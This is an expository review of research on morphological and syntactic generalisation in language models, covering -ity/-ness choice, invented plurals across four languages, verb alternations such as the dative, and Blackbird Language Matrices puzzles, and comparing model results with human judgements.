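According to Pinker and Prince's theory, speakers make regular forms by rule instead of storing them, so frequency shouldn't matter. But GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur more than 100 times than about nouns that occur up to ten times. This was true for all 12 prompts and all ten endings, even one as regular as -less. The percentage increase in confidence was larger for endings that vary more between -ity and -ness. An exemplar account predicts this, because the strength of the memory for a word matters more when similar words take different endings.

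The second finding is weaker evidence for the influence of neighbours than it appears, because a percentage increase depends on the starting point. Suppose high frequency adds one unit of confidence to every ending. An ending that starts at two units gains 50%, and one that starts at five gains 20%. The variable endings start lower, so they would show the larger percentage increase even if neighbours had no influence.

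The basic frequency effect doesn't have this problem, and it is evidence against a model that never stores regular forms. But as Hofmann and colleagues note, a model could store common nouns and also have a rule for new ones. A frequency effect on familiar words can't exclude this, since training on text makes common words more probable in any case. The invented adjectives are more direct evidence, and on those the exemplar learner leads by only a small margin.

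### Whether people count types

Earlier research had suggested that people extend a pattern according to how many different words follow it, not how often those words occur. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives, with 11 judging each one, and took the majority choice as the human answer. They also tested GPT-4, asking it directly which noun it preferred because they couldn't obtain its probabilities. These are the percentages that agree with the human answer. The last column, from Hofmann and colleagues' supporting information, shows how far the raters agreed with one another, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

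| Ending | Rules, by types | Exemplars, by types | Exemplars, by tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 0.587 |
| -ish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 0.899 |
| -ive | 72.0 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 44.0 | 0.096 |
| -ous | 56.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 40.0 | 0.054 |

The learners that count types match people better than those that count tokens, and GPT-J and GPT-4 do worse than both kinds of learner. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people abstract from individual occurrences to a vocabulary of distinct words, and that the two language models don't. But the raters hardly agreed on -ive and -ous. After -ous, thirteen preferred -ity and nine preferred -ness. Another 11 raters might well have produced a different majority for many of the words, so these two rows are weak evidence that GPT-4 is less human-like than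 GPT-J.

A separate test on 2,835 rare English words supports the same inference without relying on these raters. People find a rare word like "precancellation" fairly familiar because they know its parts. In existing ratings, words that divide into known parts were more familiar on average than words that don't. GPT-J gave the divisible words slightly lower probabilities than the others.

The evidence that GPT-4, a larger model, is sensitive to how often words occur is better than the evidence that it compares exemplars, so the original finding seems to carry over only in part. For the 50 adjectives ending in -ous, GPT-4 agreed with the exemplar learner on 40 when the learner counted tokens and on 32 when it counted types, compared with 38 and 34 for the rule learner. For adjectives ending in -ive, no learner agreed with GPT-4 on more than half, and with token counts the exemplar learner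 agreed on 25 and the rule learner on 24.

### How far the result reaches

The study tested GPT-J, a 2021 model with about six billion parameters, on one kind of word formation in one language. Some later writing extends the result beyond these limits. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the "friquish" example as evidence that language models in general work mainly by analogy to stored examples, and describes the basic computation of a transformer as analogical pattern matching. "Friquish" is a particularly poor example because a rule and an analogy would produce the same noun.

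The study also tested only one rule learner, which uses the most reliable rule that fits a word. Rules with confidence scores can be very narrow, covering perhaps a handful of similar adjectives. A learner that added up the scores of all the rules that fit, and weighted them by token frequency, could come close to a similarity vote. The results are evidence against the learner that Hofmann and colleagues tested, and against a rule that ignores individual words, but not against every system of probabilistic rules. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) rejects the assumption that generalising requires algebraic rules. It describes language as a combination of patterns of many sizes and degrees of abstraction. On this view, a choice between one rule and a store of whole words is too narrow.

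Two later lines of work support different answers. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tests the choice between "a" and "an" before an invented word. It gave three models a vector for a word absent from training and changed only the component related to the word's sound. This strongly shifted the choice of article in all three. The models can't have stored an article for that word, and its overall resemblance to other words barely changed, so a single relevant feature seems to control the choice, as in a rule. A model that relied on similarity to stored examples could do the same only if it gave that feature far more weight than the others.

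Spanish verbs give more support to analogy. In an irregular verb like *poner*, "to put", the forms *pongo* and *ponga* share a stem that most other present-tense forms lack. Experimenters gave 107 Spanish speakers two forms of an invented verb and asked for a third. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) describes how to give small transformers the same task. In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), people produced the expected stem 33% of the time and the models 43–49%. Models trained on a natural mix of verbs used the irregular pattern more often when the invented verb resembled real verbs that have it. People's answers didn't depend on this resemblance, so exemplar analogy describes the models better than it describes people. Familiar words also seem to matter beyond word endings. Wilson and Frank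 (2026) found in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* that models could use an invented verb in the passive only when it could take on a familiar verb's meaning.

### Invented plurals in four languages

Other researchers use invented words to compare languages. These tests come from a 1958 experiment by Jean Berko, who showed children a creature called a "wug" and asked what two of them would be called. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and 160 people on the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. People got 84.8% right in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. BERT got almost nothing right, probably because it fills a blank with one entry from a fixed vocabulary. The other five models,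 which included GPT-4, DeepSeek and Grok 3, did about as well as people overall and better in English. Four of the five got every Spanish plural right.

The five models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. Pantelidou and colleagues found that a language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did. They used the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training text, which they didn't know.

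Four languages are very few for this comparison. Both hypotheses predict that English will come first and Spanish second, so they differ only on the order of Greek, which is more complex, and Catalan, which has fewer speakers. The models did better in Greek, as the hypothesis about speakers predicts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Regularity probably matters too. Pantelidou and colleagues suggest that English came second because some of its invented nouns resemble nouns with irregular plurals. They also note that, in a 2023 study by Weissweiler and others, ChatGPT-3.5 formed invented plurals better in German than in English, even though German plurals are more complex and the model was trained on more English text.

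High scores on this test are weak evidence that the models use rules, because Pantelidou and colleagues made each invented noun by changing the first consonant of a real one. "Mucumber" comes from "cucumber" and "rospital" from "hospital", so a solver could copy the plural of the nearest real word and be right almost every time. The errors are more informative. For "sungus", both people and models sometimes answered "sungi", which the test counts as wrong. A solver could get this answer by copying "fungus" and "fungi", or by using a narrow rule that turns -us into -i.

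## Verb alternations: carrying a verb from one sentence frame to another

A verb alternation tests whether a learner who has met a verb in one sentence frame can predict how it behaves in another. Someone who hears "I daxed the racket to my friend" will probably also accept "I daxed my friend the racket", even if they have never met the verb in that frame. They must work out that the racket moves and the friend receives it, because the two nouns swap places and "to" disappears. Copying a similar word helps less here than it does with plurals, where a solver can get the plural of "mucumber" by copying "cucumber".

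"Dax" behaves here like "give", which takes part in the dative alternation. One frame puts the recipient after a preposition (the prepositional frame), and the other puts it straight after the verb (the double-object frame). The spray/load alternation works similarly, with a thing that moves and the place where it ends up. But many verbs with a suitable meaning refuse one of the frames. Kann, Warstadt and colleagues (2018) give these examples in *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings*:

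| Verb | Accepts | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| give | Liz gave a gift to the boy / Liz gave the boy a gift | |
| administer | Liz administered a test to the kid | Liz administered the kid a test |
| charge | Liz charged Jon $50 | Liz charged $50 to Jon |
| load | Sue loaded wood onto the truck / Sue loaded the truck with wood | |
| pour | Carla poured lemonade into the pitcher | Carla poured the pitcher with lemonade |
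| coat | Sue coated the deck with paint | Sue coated paint on the deck |

"Spray" accepts both frames, but "pour", which is close in meaning, does not, so the exceptions are hard to predict. A learner that applied the alternation to every verb of transfer would produce errors such as "administered the kid a test". One that used each verb only in the frames it had heard would avoid such errors, but it could not use a new verb like "dax" in a second frame. Adult speakers can do this and still avoid most of the errors.

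### Early tests with verb vectors and new verbs

The first experiments used models that are now long out of date. Kann and colleagues took 515 verbs from Beth Levin's 1993 catalogue of English verb classes and trained a small classifier to predict, from a verb's vector alone, which frames the verb allows. They also generated nearly 10,000 sentences, such as the acceptable "Betty draped the blanket over the couch" and the unacceptable "Betty draped the couch with the blanket", and trained a second classifier to predict from a sentence's vector whether the sentence is acceptable. The training and test sentences used different verbs and nouns, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing particular words.

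The table shows the results for sentences. The correlation is 1 for perfect judgements and 0 for judgements unrelated to the right answers, however common each answer is. The last column shows the accuracy from always giving the more common answer.

| Alternation | Example | Correlation | Accuracy (%) | Common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood object | Ada clapped her hands / Ada clapped | 0.753 | 87.4 | 53.7 |
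| Causative | Jessica dropped the vase / The vase dropped | 0.603 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| "There" | Fear remained in my mind / There remained fear in my mind | 0.528 | 72.9 | 77.5 |
| Dative | Liz gave a gift to the boy / Liz gave the boy a gift | 0.413 | 76.0 | 82.1 |
| Spray/load | Sue loaded wood onto the truck / Sue loaded the truck with wood | 0.323 | 66.2 | 60.3 |

The dative and spray/load alternations were the hardest, although spray/load supplied more than half of the sentences. The understood-object sentences were the easiest, possibly because of a surface cue. As Kann and colleagues point out, "clap" occurs most often with "hand", and "blink" with "eye", so a classifier could rely on whether the verb and object usually occur together, without using any information about frames.

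Even a perfect score from these classifiers would not show whether a model can carry a verb from one frame to the other, because a verb's vector summarises all the contexts in which the verb occurred, usually including both frames.

In *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020) tested whether BERT could carry a new verb from one sentence frame to a partner frame. They added an invented verb to BERT's vocabulary and trained BERT on a single sentence containing it, changing only the numbers that represented the new verb. They hid the nouns, so the input looked something like "The ___ will dax the ___ to the ___" and the only cues were word order and small words such as "to". They compared the verb's probability in the partner frame with its average probability in unrelated frames. BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the partner frame 82% of the time,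 compared with 50% for guessing, and on about half of the tests it did so nearly every time.

BERT failed only when carrying a verb from a frame with an object to one without. After "The boy will dax himself", it was right about 25% of the time on "The boy will dax", and about 75% of the time in the other direction. Thrush and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards transitive verbs. Other researchers have since built eight-sentence puzzles from alternations that add or drop an object, such as "the player rolled the ball" and "the ball rolled".

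The 82% also somewhat overstates knowledge of which frames go together. The partner frame only had to beat an average of unrelated frames, and a general preference for direct objects would often be enough for that.

Real verbs let researchers compare models with people. For *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020) collected 50,136 judgements from 1,011 people on 5,000 pairs of dative sentences. The pairs covered 200 verbs, half of which Levin classified as alternating and half as allowing only the prepositional frame. The recipients ranged from "him" to "a man from work" because length and definiteness also affect which frame people prefer.

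In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) later measured how well a small version of GPT-2 matched these judgements. Across 155 of the verbs, the correlation was 0.59, so the model's preferences account for about a third of the variation between verbs. Most of these verbs presumably appeared many times in GPT-2's training data, so it could have learned how each one is used separately.

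### A verb unlike any known verb

In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) separated two kinds of transfer. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

The first experiment paired a familiar verb with new nouns. The models were trained on twelve sentences in one frame, such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door", and then had to place the new nouns in 78 other structures, including "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?". Accuracy was between 81% and 89%. Training had moved the vector for "thax" close to those of mass nouns that name sprayable things, so the models could treat it like those nouns, whose place in both frames they had learned during pretraining. Accuracy was still 4.5 to 9.7 points lower when the nouns came in a different order than in training.

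The second experiment removed this shortcut by inventing the verb. In sentences like "The [subject] has always blorked the [object]", six nouns could be subjects and six others could be objects. Wilson and colleagues chose nouns that had shown no preference for either position, so "blork" resembled no existing verb. They then compared each noun's probability in the right and the wrong position. Suppose "gamer" is one of the subjects and "mushroom" one of the objects. These are the percentages correct, counting only nouns that the model had learned to place in the original sentences:

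| Type of sentence | Illustration | RoBERTa | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, subject first | Has the gamer blorked the mushroom? | 66.7 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| Active, object first | Which mushroom has the gamer blorked? | 53.6 | 54.2 | 49.4 |
| Passive, subject first | Which gamer was the mushroom blorked by? | 44.8 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Passive, object first | The mushroom was blorked by the gamer | 39.5 | 55.7 | 39.9 |

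The models did well only when the order was subject, verb, object, as in training. A model that put the usual subjects before the verb and the usual objects after it would reverse the answers in the last row, and RoBERTa and DistilBERT scored below 50% on it. One of five other versions of BERT, trained from different random starting points, scored 21.4%.

Some English verbs, such as "cost", have no passive. Nobody says "five dollars are cost by five tickets", and a cautious learner might assume that "blork" has no passive either. Wilson and colleagues found that the models treated "cost" much as they treated "blork", so the passive results are ambiguous. The models were also near chance on questions like "Which mushroom has the gamer blorked?", shown in the second row of the table. The same objection doesn't apply to those results, because Wilson and colleagues know of no verb that forbids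 such questions.

The 2023 study assumed that people could do this, and Wilson and Frank have since tested that assumption. People learned "blorked" from 12 active sentences by dragging nouns into the gaps and being told whether they were right. They then completed 80 active and passive sentences without feedback. The verb took white things as subjects and red things as objects, a combination that fits no English verb. People did almost as well on the passive sentences as on the active ones, and the statistical comparison favoured no difference by 16 to 1. All the models did worse on the passive sentences, even when buildings acted on vehicles, which fits a few rarer verbs such as "shelter". They succeeded only when people acted on drinks, where "blork" could mean something like "sip".

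This is good evidence that these models depend on resemblance to known verbs where people don't. But the largest has 2.8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the models people now use.

### Small models trained on controlled text

Researchers can train a small model on text they can search and edit, which lets them find out which verbs appeared in which frames in its training text.

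In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim (2024) trained models with 8.4 million parameters on about four million words of speech to young children. In the training text, 26 verbs occurred in only one of the two dative frames. Twelve of these, such as "deliver", alternate in ordinary English, and fourteen, such as "say", don't. The models accepted the unseen frame more readily for verbs like "deliver" than for verbs like "say". If they had only recorded which verb went with which frame, they would have treated the two groups alike, so the rest of the context must have contained some clue, perhaps about what kinds of things people deliver and say.

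To find out which clues matter for a new verb, Misra and Kim gave the models one sentence with the invented verb "pilked" in one frame. They changed only the vector for "pilked", then measured the probability the models assigned to it in natural sentences with the other frame. They repeated this with 36,288 first sentences, varying the length of the theme and the recipient and whether each was a pronoun, living, definite, or already mentioned.

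English speakers tend to put pronouns, definite phrases, things already mentioned and short phrases first. Misra and Kim scored each first sentence by how well it followed these habits, with a further point each for a living recipient and a lifeless theme:

score = recipient features (0 to 4) + theme features (0 to 4) + length term

The length term is log(difference in words) + 1, and it is negative if the longer phrase comes first. "Laura pilked her a box with blocks" scores 4 + 4 + 2.1 = 10.1. "Mark pilked a cup with water her" scores 0 + 0 − 2.1 = −2.1 because both objects are in unusual positions.

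The models used "pilked" in the other frame more readily when the first sentence had a higher score. This way of scoring the features predicted the models' behaviour better in both directions than the 127 others. The phrase right after the verb had about three times as much influence as the phrase after that.

Misra and Kim relate this to statistical preemption, in which learners take one form as evidence against another they had expected. A listener who hears "Laura pilked a box with blocks to her" might wonder why the speaker didn't say "pilked her a box with blocks", and conclude that "pilk" doesn't allow it. Another possible explanation is that an awkward sentence is a poor way to learn a verb and leaves the model with a vector that fits badly in any frame. Preemption predicts a loss specific to the other frame, so one would need to check whether awkward sentences also make "pilked" less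 probable in the frame in which the model learned it.

Yao and colleagues changed the whole training text. They wanted to know why models, like people, prefer "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" to "She gave the boy who signed up for class it". The models may have read many datives in which the short phrase came first. Or they may have picked up a habit that runs through English generally. Yao and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on several versions of an 88-million-word corpus and tested them on 2,000 pairs of dative sentences. In this table, a more negative correlation means a stronger preference for putting the short phrase first:

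| Training text | Correlation between relative length and choice of frame |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Every dative accompanied by its counterpart in the other frame | −0.33 |
| No datives | −0.24 |
| No verbs followed by two arguments of any kind | −0.22 |
| Every dative switched to the other frame | 0.03 |

About half of the preference remained in models that had read essentially no datives. The automatic search missed a few, about one sentence in 4,000, so Yao and colleagues added a similar number of reversed datives to cancel them out. Switching every dative removed the preference but didn't reverse it, so the rest of the text was still pushing the models toward the original preference.

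They then took the corpus without datives and reordered the phrases in every sentence. Models trained on text with short phrases first kept the usual preference. The preference disappeared when long phrases came first, and it reversed when each phrase also ended with its main word, as in Japanese. The models must therefore have carried over an ordering pattern from other kinds of sentence. This is a better result for indirect evidence than Oba and colleagues got with invented words, although here both sentences in a pair are usually grammatical and the model only has to prefer one.

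However, this habit concerns length and order. A model can put short phrases first without knowing which noun is the recipient, so transfer from other sentences is not by itself evidence of a rule about roles. Whether the recipient is a living thing is more closely related to its role, but Yao and colleagues found that this had no general effect. The models favoured "write me a letter" over "write a letter to me", but "leave it to me" over "leave me it". These differences between verbs were much the same in the models trained without datives, so the models must have learned them from the verbs' other uses.

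### One form with two meanings

The tests so far measure whether a model can connect two forms with the same roles. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model can distinguish sentences with the same form and different meanings. "I brushed my hair smooth" and "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" both have the sequence noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, adjective, but the brushing made the hair smooth, while the scholars were already alive when they were buried.

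| Form | Familiar meaning | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, adjective | I brushed my hair smooth | A famous emperor buried scholars alive |
| noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, "to" phrase | We exported nickel to the United States | I introduced her to my boss |
| noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, "with" phrase | Samsung flooded the market with advertising | I use a mouse with my left hand |

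The task was natural language inference. For the scholars, "Burying the scholars caused them to be alive" counts as a contradiction. The first set of 435 items covered eight common patterns, often with unusual words. The second set had 99 items with the less familiar meanings of five of those patterns. These are the proportions correct without solved examples:

| Solver | Common patterns | Same form, other meaning | Drop |
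|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The reasoning model o1 had the largest drop. Solved examples raised GPT-4o's score on the common patterns to 0.96 but didn't help it with the other meanings.

One of GPT-4o's errors suggests that it applied the common pattern where it doesn't belong. Given "I bought the apples fresh", it answered that "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them" was a contradiction. That would be right if buying the apples had made them fresh, as hammering metal flat makes it flat. The models made almost the opposite mistake with "blork", when they failed to extend a general pattern to a new verb. In this test, a rule stated only over noun phrases, verbs and adjectives can't give the answer, because both kinds of sentence arrange them in the same way.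 The solver has to consider what brushing and burying do.

The human score measures how often one of the researchers agreed with the original labels, not how ordinary readers would perform. They might call some of the contradictions neutral. All the models date from 2024, so the drop describes an earlier generation.

### "Stopped the car" and "caused the car to stop"

Verbs that alternate like "roll" also have a longer paraphrase. "Larry stopped the car" is a lexical causative, in which the verb "stopped" itself expresses the causing. "Larry caused the car to stop" is a periphrastic causative, which expresses the causing with a separate verb, "caused". The longer version suggests that Larry stopped the car in an unusual way, such as by jumping in front of it. Linguists explain this by the principle that unusual wording signals an unusual situation.

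In *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (September 2026), Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu tested whether models draw this inference. Their 188 items used 15 verbs, including "melt", "break" and "roll". Each item paired a causative sentence with a statement that the person acted "in a normal, direct way" or "in an unusual or indirect way". According to the principle, "The chef melted the butter" should entail the first statement and contradict the second, and "The chef caused the butter to melt" should do the reverse.

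| Model | Prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | none (trained on MNLI) | 0 |
| BART | none (trained on MNLI) | 0 |
| RoBERTa | none (trained on MNLI) | 2.7 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | standard entailment question | 0 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | asked to reason about the speaker's wording first | 21.8 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | given the principle, with the Larry examples | 100 |

DeBERTa answered "neutral" every time, and so did Gemini when given the standard question. Butnaru and colleagues conclude that the models miss a distinction that people make, but "neutral" is defensible. "Larry stopped the car" doesn't strictly entail that he stopped it in the normal way, and MNLI mostly trains models to judge strict consequences. The scoring never accepts "neutral", so a model that followed the usual definition of entailment would get 0%.

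The expected answers come from linguistic theory, since nobody asked people to judge these items. The human evidence comes from an earlier experiment by the psychologist Phillip Wolff, in which people described events. For indirect causes, they chose the longer form about 85% of the time and the short one about 5%. For direct causes, they chose the short form only about 58% of the time and the longer one about 38%. So people do make the distinction, but saying that someone "caused the butter to melt" does not rule out that they melted it in the ordinary way.

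The perfect score in the last row is also weak evidence, because the prompt explained which form goes with which kind of event. It shows that Gemini can apply this principle to new verbs after being told it. The result from the prompt that asked Gemini to reason is more informative. With that prompt, Gemini recovered some of the expected entailments but rarely the contradictions.

A further check on DeBERTa shows how easily one can mistake form for meaning. A simple classifier using DeBERTa's internal vectors could tell the two causatives apart perfectly. But a similar classifier did nearly as well at separating "melted the butter" from sentences like "wanted the butter to melt", which don't express causation, so it was probably detecting the extra clause.

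### Verb memory, general rules and children's errors

Children have to learn that some verbs alternate and others don't. They apply patterns too widely at first, as in "goed". Misra and Kim describe an experiment in which three-year-olds heard an invented verb in the double-object frame and then used it in the prepositional one, but were reluctant to do the reverse. The small models trained on child-directed speech had the same asymmetry. However, Misra and Kim measured the two directions on different sets of sentences, so part of the difference may come from the sentences.

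Errors like "goed" are good evidence that children have learned a general pattern, since they are unlikely to have heard them. It is harder to explain how they learn to stop making these errors. According to the preemption account, a child keeps hearing "went" where "goed" would fit and eventually gives up "goed". Adults similarly avoid "explain me this" because they always hear "explain this to me".

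Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) report in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* that larger models could interpret words, even invented ones, in constructions that don't normally take them. But with invented words, even the largest models didn't avoid combinations that people avoid. Bonial and colleagues suggest that this is because training text contains the combinations people used but doesn't show which ones they avoided. The matter isn't settled, since *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) presents causal evidence for preemption in language models.

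A missing form is only informative if there was an occasion to use it. Zhao (2026) makes this precise in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, a theory of human learning that doesn't test language models. Suppose a learner has some initial confidence that a verb allows a frame, and expects speakers to use that frame on a fixed share of occasions if it is allowed. After n occasions on which nobody uses it:

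log-odds that it is allowed = initial log-odds + n × log(1 − expected share)

In one of Zhao's examples, a learner is 90% sure of one combination and expects it on 30% of occasions. The learner is 60% sure of a second combination and expects it on 4% of occasions. After six occasions without either, confidence in the first has fallen to about 51%, below the second, which has fallen only to about 54%. A learner can therefore start with a broad rule and still learn exceptions for particular verbs without correction.

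Neither a list of verbs nor a single rule accounts for the models' results. A list can't explain why Misra and Kim's models preferred the unseen frame for "deliver" over the unseen frame for "say", and a rule that moves roles between frames regardless of the verb can't explain why "blork" worked in the passive only when it resembled "sip". Both results would fit an intermediate account, in which a model treats a new verb like known verbs that occur in similar contexts. It could do this by exemplar analogy or by a set of narrow rules for classes of verbs, and these experiments, like those with nouns in -ity and -ness, can't distinguish the two.

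Misra and Kim studied only fully trained models, so their results can't show whether those models, like children, went through a stage of accepting errors such as "they said me hello" before learning to reject them.

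## Alternations set as multiple-choice puzzles

Teaching a model one new verb at a time doesn't settle whether it has a rule for a class of verbs or copies the closest verbs it knows. In Blackbird Language Matrices (BLMs), each puzzle instead lays out most of an alternation in seven sentences, and the solver picks the eighth from a list in which every wrong option breaks a known rule. The computational linguist Paola Merlo introduced the format with Aixiu An and Maria Rodriguez in 2022, and she and her colleagues gave it a general definition in 2026.

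### From shapes to sentences

Merlo modelled the puzzles on Raven's Progressive Matrices. In one such matrix, a red dot moves one place clockwise with each step to the right, and a blue square moves one place anticlockwise with each step down. Someone who finds both rules can work out the missing picture and choose it from a set of similar ones.

A BLM has sentences in place of pictures. The seven given sentences are the context set, and the options are the answer set. Three layers of rules determine the missing sentence:

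| Layer | Label | What it covers in a puzzle about "break" |
|---|---|---|
| Visible form | E (external) | Whether the verb is active or passive, and how many participants the sentence names |
| Hidden roles | I (internal) | Which noun is the agent and which is the theme |
| Progression | R (relational) | How the sentences change from one to the next |

Merlo and colleagues object that digit matrices like those of Webb and colleagues leave out part of Raven's puzzle, because the solver is given the objects and their properties instead of having to find them. In a BLM, the solver gets ordinary sentences and has to find the phrases and their roles.

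### The "break" puzzle

These are the seven context sentences for "break":

1. The witch breaks an oath within seconds
2. The witch breaks an oath by chance
3. An oath is broken by the witch within seconds
4. An oath is broken by the witch by chance
5. An oath is broken within seconds
6. An oath is broken by chance
7. An oath breaks within seconds

The endings alternate between "within seconds" and "by chance", so the eighth sentence should end in "by chance" and otherwise match the seventh. The letters at the start of each label give the layers that the option breaks:

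| Option | Label | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An oath breaks by chance | Correct | |
| The witch breaks by chance | I-Int | The agent is the subject instead of the theme |
| An oath is broken by the witch | ER-Pass | The verb is passive and the ending is missing |
| The witch is broken by an oath | IER-Pass | The same, with the nouns swapped |
| An oath breaks the witch | R-Trans | The verb has an object and the ending is missing |
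| The witch breaks an oath | IR-Trans | The same, with the nouns swapped |
| An oath breaks by the witch | E-WrBy | "By" introduces the agent after an active verb |
| The witch breaks by an oath | IE-WrBy | The same, with the nouns swapped |

Some of these distractors, such as "The witch breaks an oath", are good English and wrong only because they don't continue the sequence. The labels are also imprecise. "An oath breaks the witch" makes the oath the agent, but its label has no I because the oath is still the subject. Merlo and colleagues acknowledge that all the distractors involve some mistake about roles.

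### One answer set, two right answers

For verbs that drop their object, like "eat" and "paint", the puzzles have the same template as for "break", except that the seventh sentence has the agent as its subject. The answer set has the same eight structures, but a different one is correct. The sentences with "eat" below are invented to fit the template:

| | Change of state | Object drop |
|---|---|---|
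| First sentence | The witch breaks an oath within seconds | The witch eats an apple within seconds |
| Seventh sentence | An oath breaks within seconds | The witch eats within seconds |
| Option with the theme as subject | An oath breaks by chance (right) | An apple eats by chance (wrong) |
| Option with the agent as subject | The witch breaks by chance (wrong) | The witch eats by chance (right) |

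A solver that always chose agents as subjects would therefore fail on "break", and one that always chose themes would fail on "eat". But this only rules out such shortcuts if the same solver has to handle both classes, and the published experiments use a separate training set for each class. A solver trained only on verbs like "break" can do well by always choosing themes. Since most agents in the examples are people and most themes are things, it might do well just by choosing things over people.

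A solver could use two other shortcuts. When the words stay the same throughout a puzzle, it can join the start of the seventh sentence to the end of the sixth. For example, "An oath breaks" plus "by chance" gives the right answer, and the same method works for "eat". The right answer also has the same structure in every puzzle of a class, so a solver could learn that structure and ignore the context. Running the solver without the seven sentences would measure this, much as hiding half of each option did for word analogies.

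Samo and Merlo (2026) concede in *Datasets for Verb Alternations across Languages* that this template is analogical only in a weak sense, because a model can learn to associate surface patterns without representing how the alternation works.

### Three levels of word variation

To make copying harder, the puzzles come in three types. Samo, Nastase and colleagues (2023), in *BLM-s/lE*, introduced them for the spray/load alternation. The Type I example below goes from the frame with "in" to the frame with "with", and the others go the opposite way:

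| Type | What changes between sentences | Two of the context sentences | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Only the arrangement | The buyer can load the tools in bags / Bags were loaded by the buyer | The buyer can load bags with the tools |
| II | The nouns too | I can load bags with the food / Clothes were loaded by me | Visitors can load supplies in the box |
| III | The nouns and the verb too | I pumped the pipes with regular air / The grain was sown by the monks | The tomatoes splatter water all over the grill |

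In Type III, a solver can't build the answer from words it has just read. It has to treat air, grain and water alike because each is the thing that moves.

Samo and colleagues started from a real sentence for each of 30 verbs, many of them from Amazon reviews, such as "I spritz the fish with low-fat oil". They used DistilBERT to generate replacement nouns and chose five agents, five themes and five places for each verb. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 30 = 3,750 Type I puzzles, and mixing the sentences gave 15,000 puzzles of each of the other types. They tested different models on the puzzles so that the results wouldn't favour the one used to generate the words. They have no human scores for comparison.

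### The solver and its loss

Like Jiang and Merlo's solver, Merlo and colleagues' solver takes sentence vectors from a pretrained model as input. Each vector has 768 numbers and is the average of the sentence's token vectors. Merlo and colleagues tried two pretrained models, Google's encoder Electra and OpenAI's original GPT from 2018. The solver joins the seven context vectors into one list of 5,376 numbers and passes it through three layers, which output 2,688, 2,688 and 768 numbers in turn. The final 768 numbers are the predicted vector for the missing sentence.

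Each option gets a score, the dot product of its own vector with the guess, and the solver picks the option with the highest score. During training, a max-margin loss measures how far the solver is from a safe win:

loss = sum over wrong options of max(0, 1 − score of right option + score of wrong option)

Here is an example with invented scores and only three of the seven distractors:

| Option | Score | Contribution to the loss |
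|---|---|---|
| An oath breaks by chance (right) | 3.0 | |
| The witch breaks by chance | 2.6 | 1 − 3.0 + 2.6 = 0.6 |
| An oath breaks the witch | 2.1 | 1 − 3.0 + 2.1 = 0.1 |
| An oath is broken by the witch | 1.2 | 1 − 3.0 + 1.2 = −0.8, which counts as 0 |

The loss is 0.7. The solver already picks the right answer, but training continues to adjust it until the right answer scores at least 1 higher than every wrong one. A distractor that already scores more than 1 below the right answer, like the last one here, no longer affects training.

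This loss trains the solver to reject the same kinds of distractor that appear in the test, which is training a prompted model doesn't get. The solver also has about 24 million weights for 2,000 training puzzles, which is ample capacity to learn the quirks of a template.

### Scores by type of training and test

Merlo and colleagues report F1 scores, which equal the proportion of puzzles solved here because the solver picks exactly one option per puzzle. On spray/load, scores were high for most combinations of training and test type. The lowest score, just above 0.40, came from training on Type I and testing on Type III. Guessing among the nine options would give 0.11.

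Merlo and colleagues conclude that varied wording doesn't prevent the solver from finding the pattern. But their solver fails on more than half of the puzzles when the words vary, so what it has learned is closely tied to the words. Samo and colleagues drew the same conclusion in 2023 from a much better result, an F1 above 0.80 on the same combination with Electra's vectors. The earlier study represented each sentence by the vector of a special first token instead of an average, scored options by cosine instead of dot product, and had more Type I puzzles for training. Neither paper establishes which of these differences mattered. A low score on these puzzles may reflect how the researchers extracted the vectors as much as what the language model has learned about "load".

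Results on the other puzzles were less regular. For verbs like "break" and "eat", the solver did unexpectedly well when trained on Type I and tested on Type III, and it scored lower in Italian than in English. Merlo and colleagues also built puzzles for subject-verb agreement, which the solver handled acceptably in English, French and Italian but less well in Romanian. They had expected varied training puzzles to make the solver more robust, but on agreement Type I training was often best, even for tests with more varied words. Varied training helped more when they first compressed the sentence vectors.

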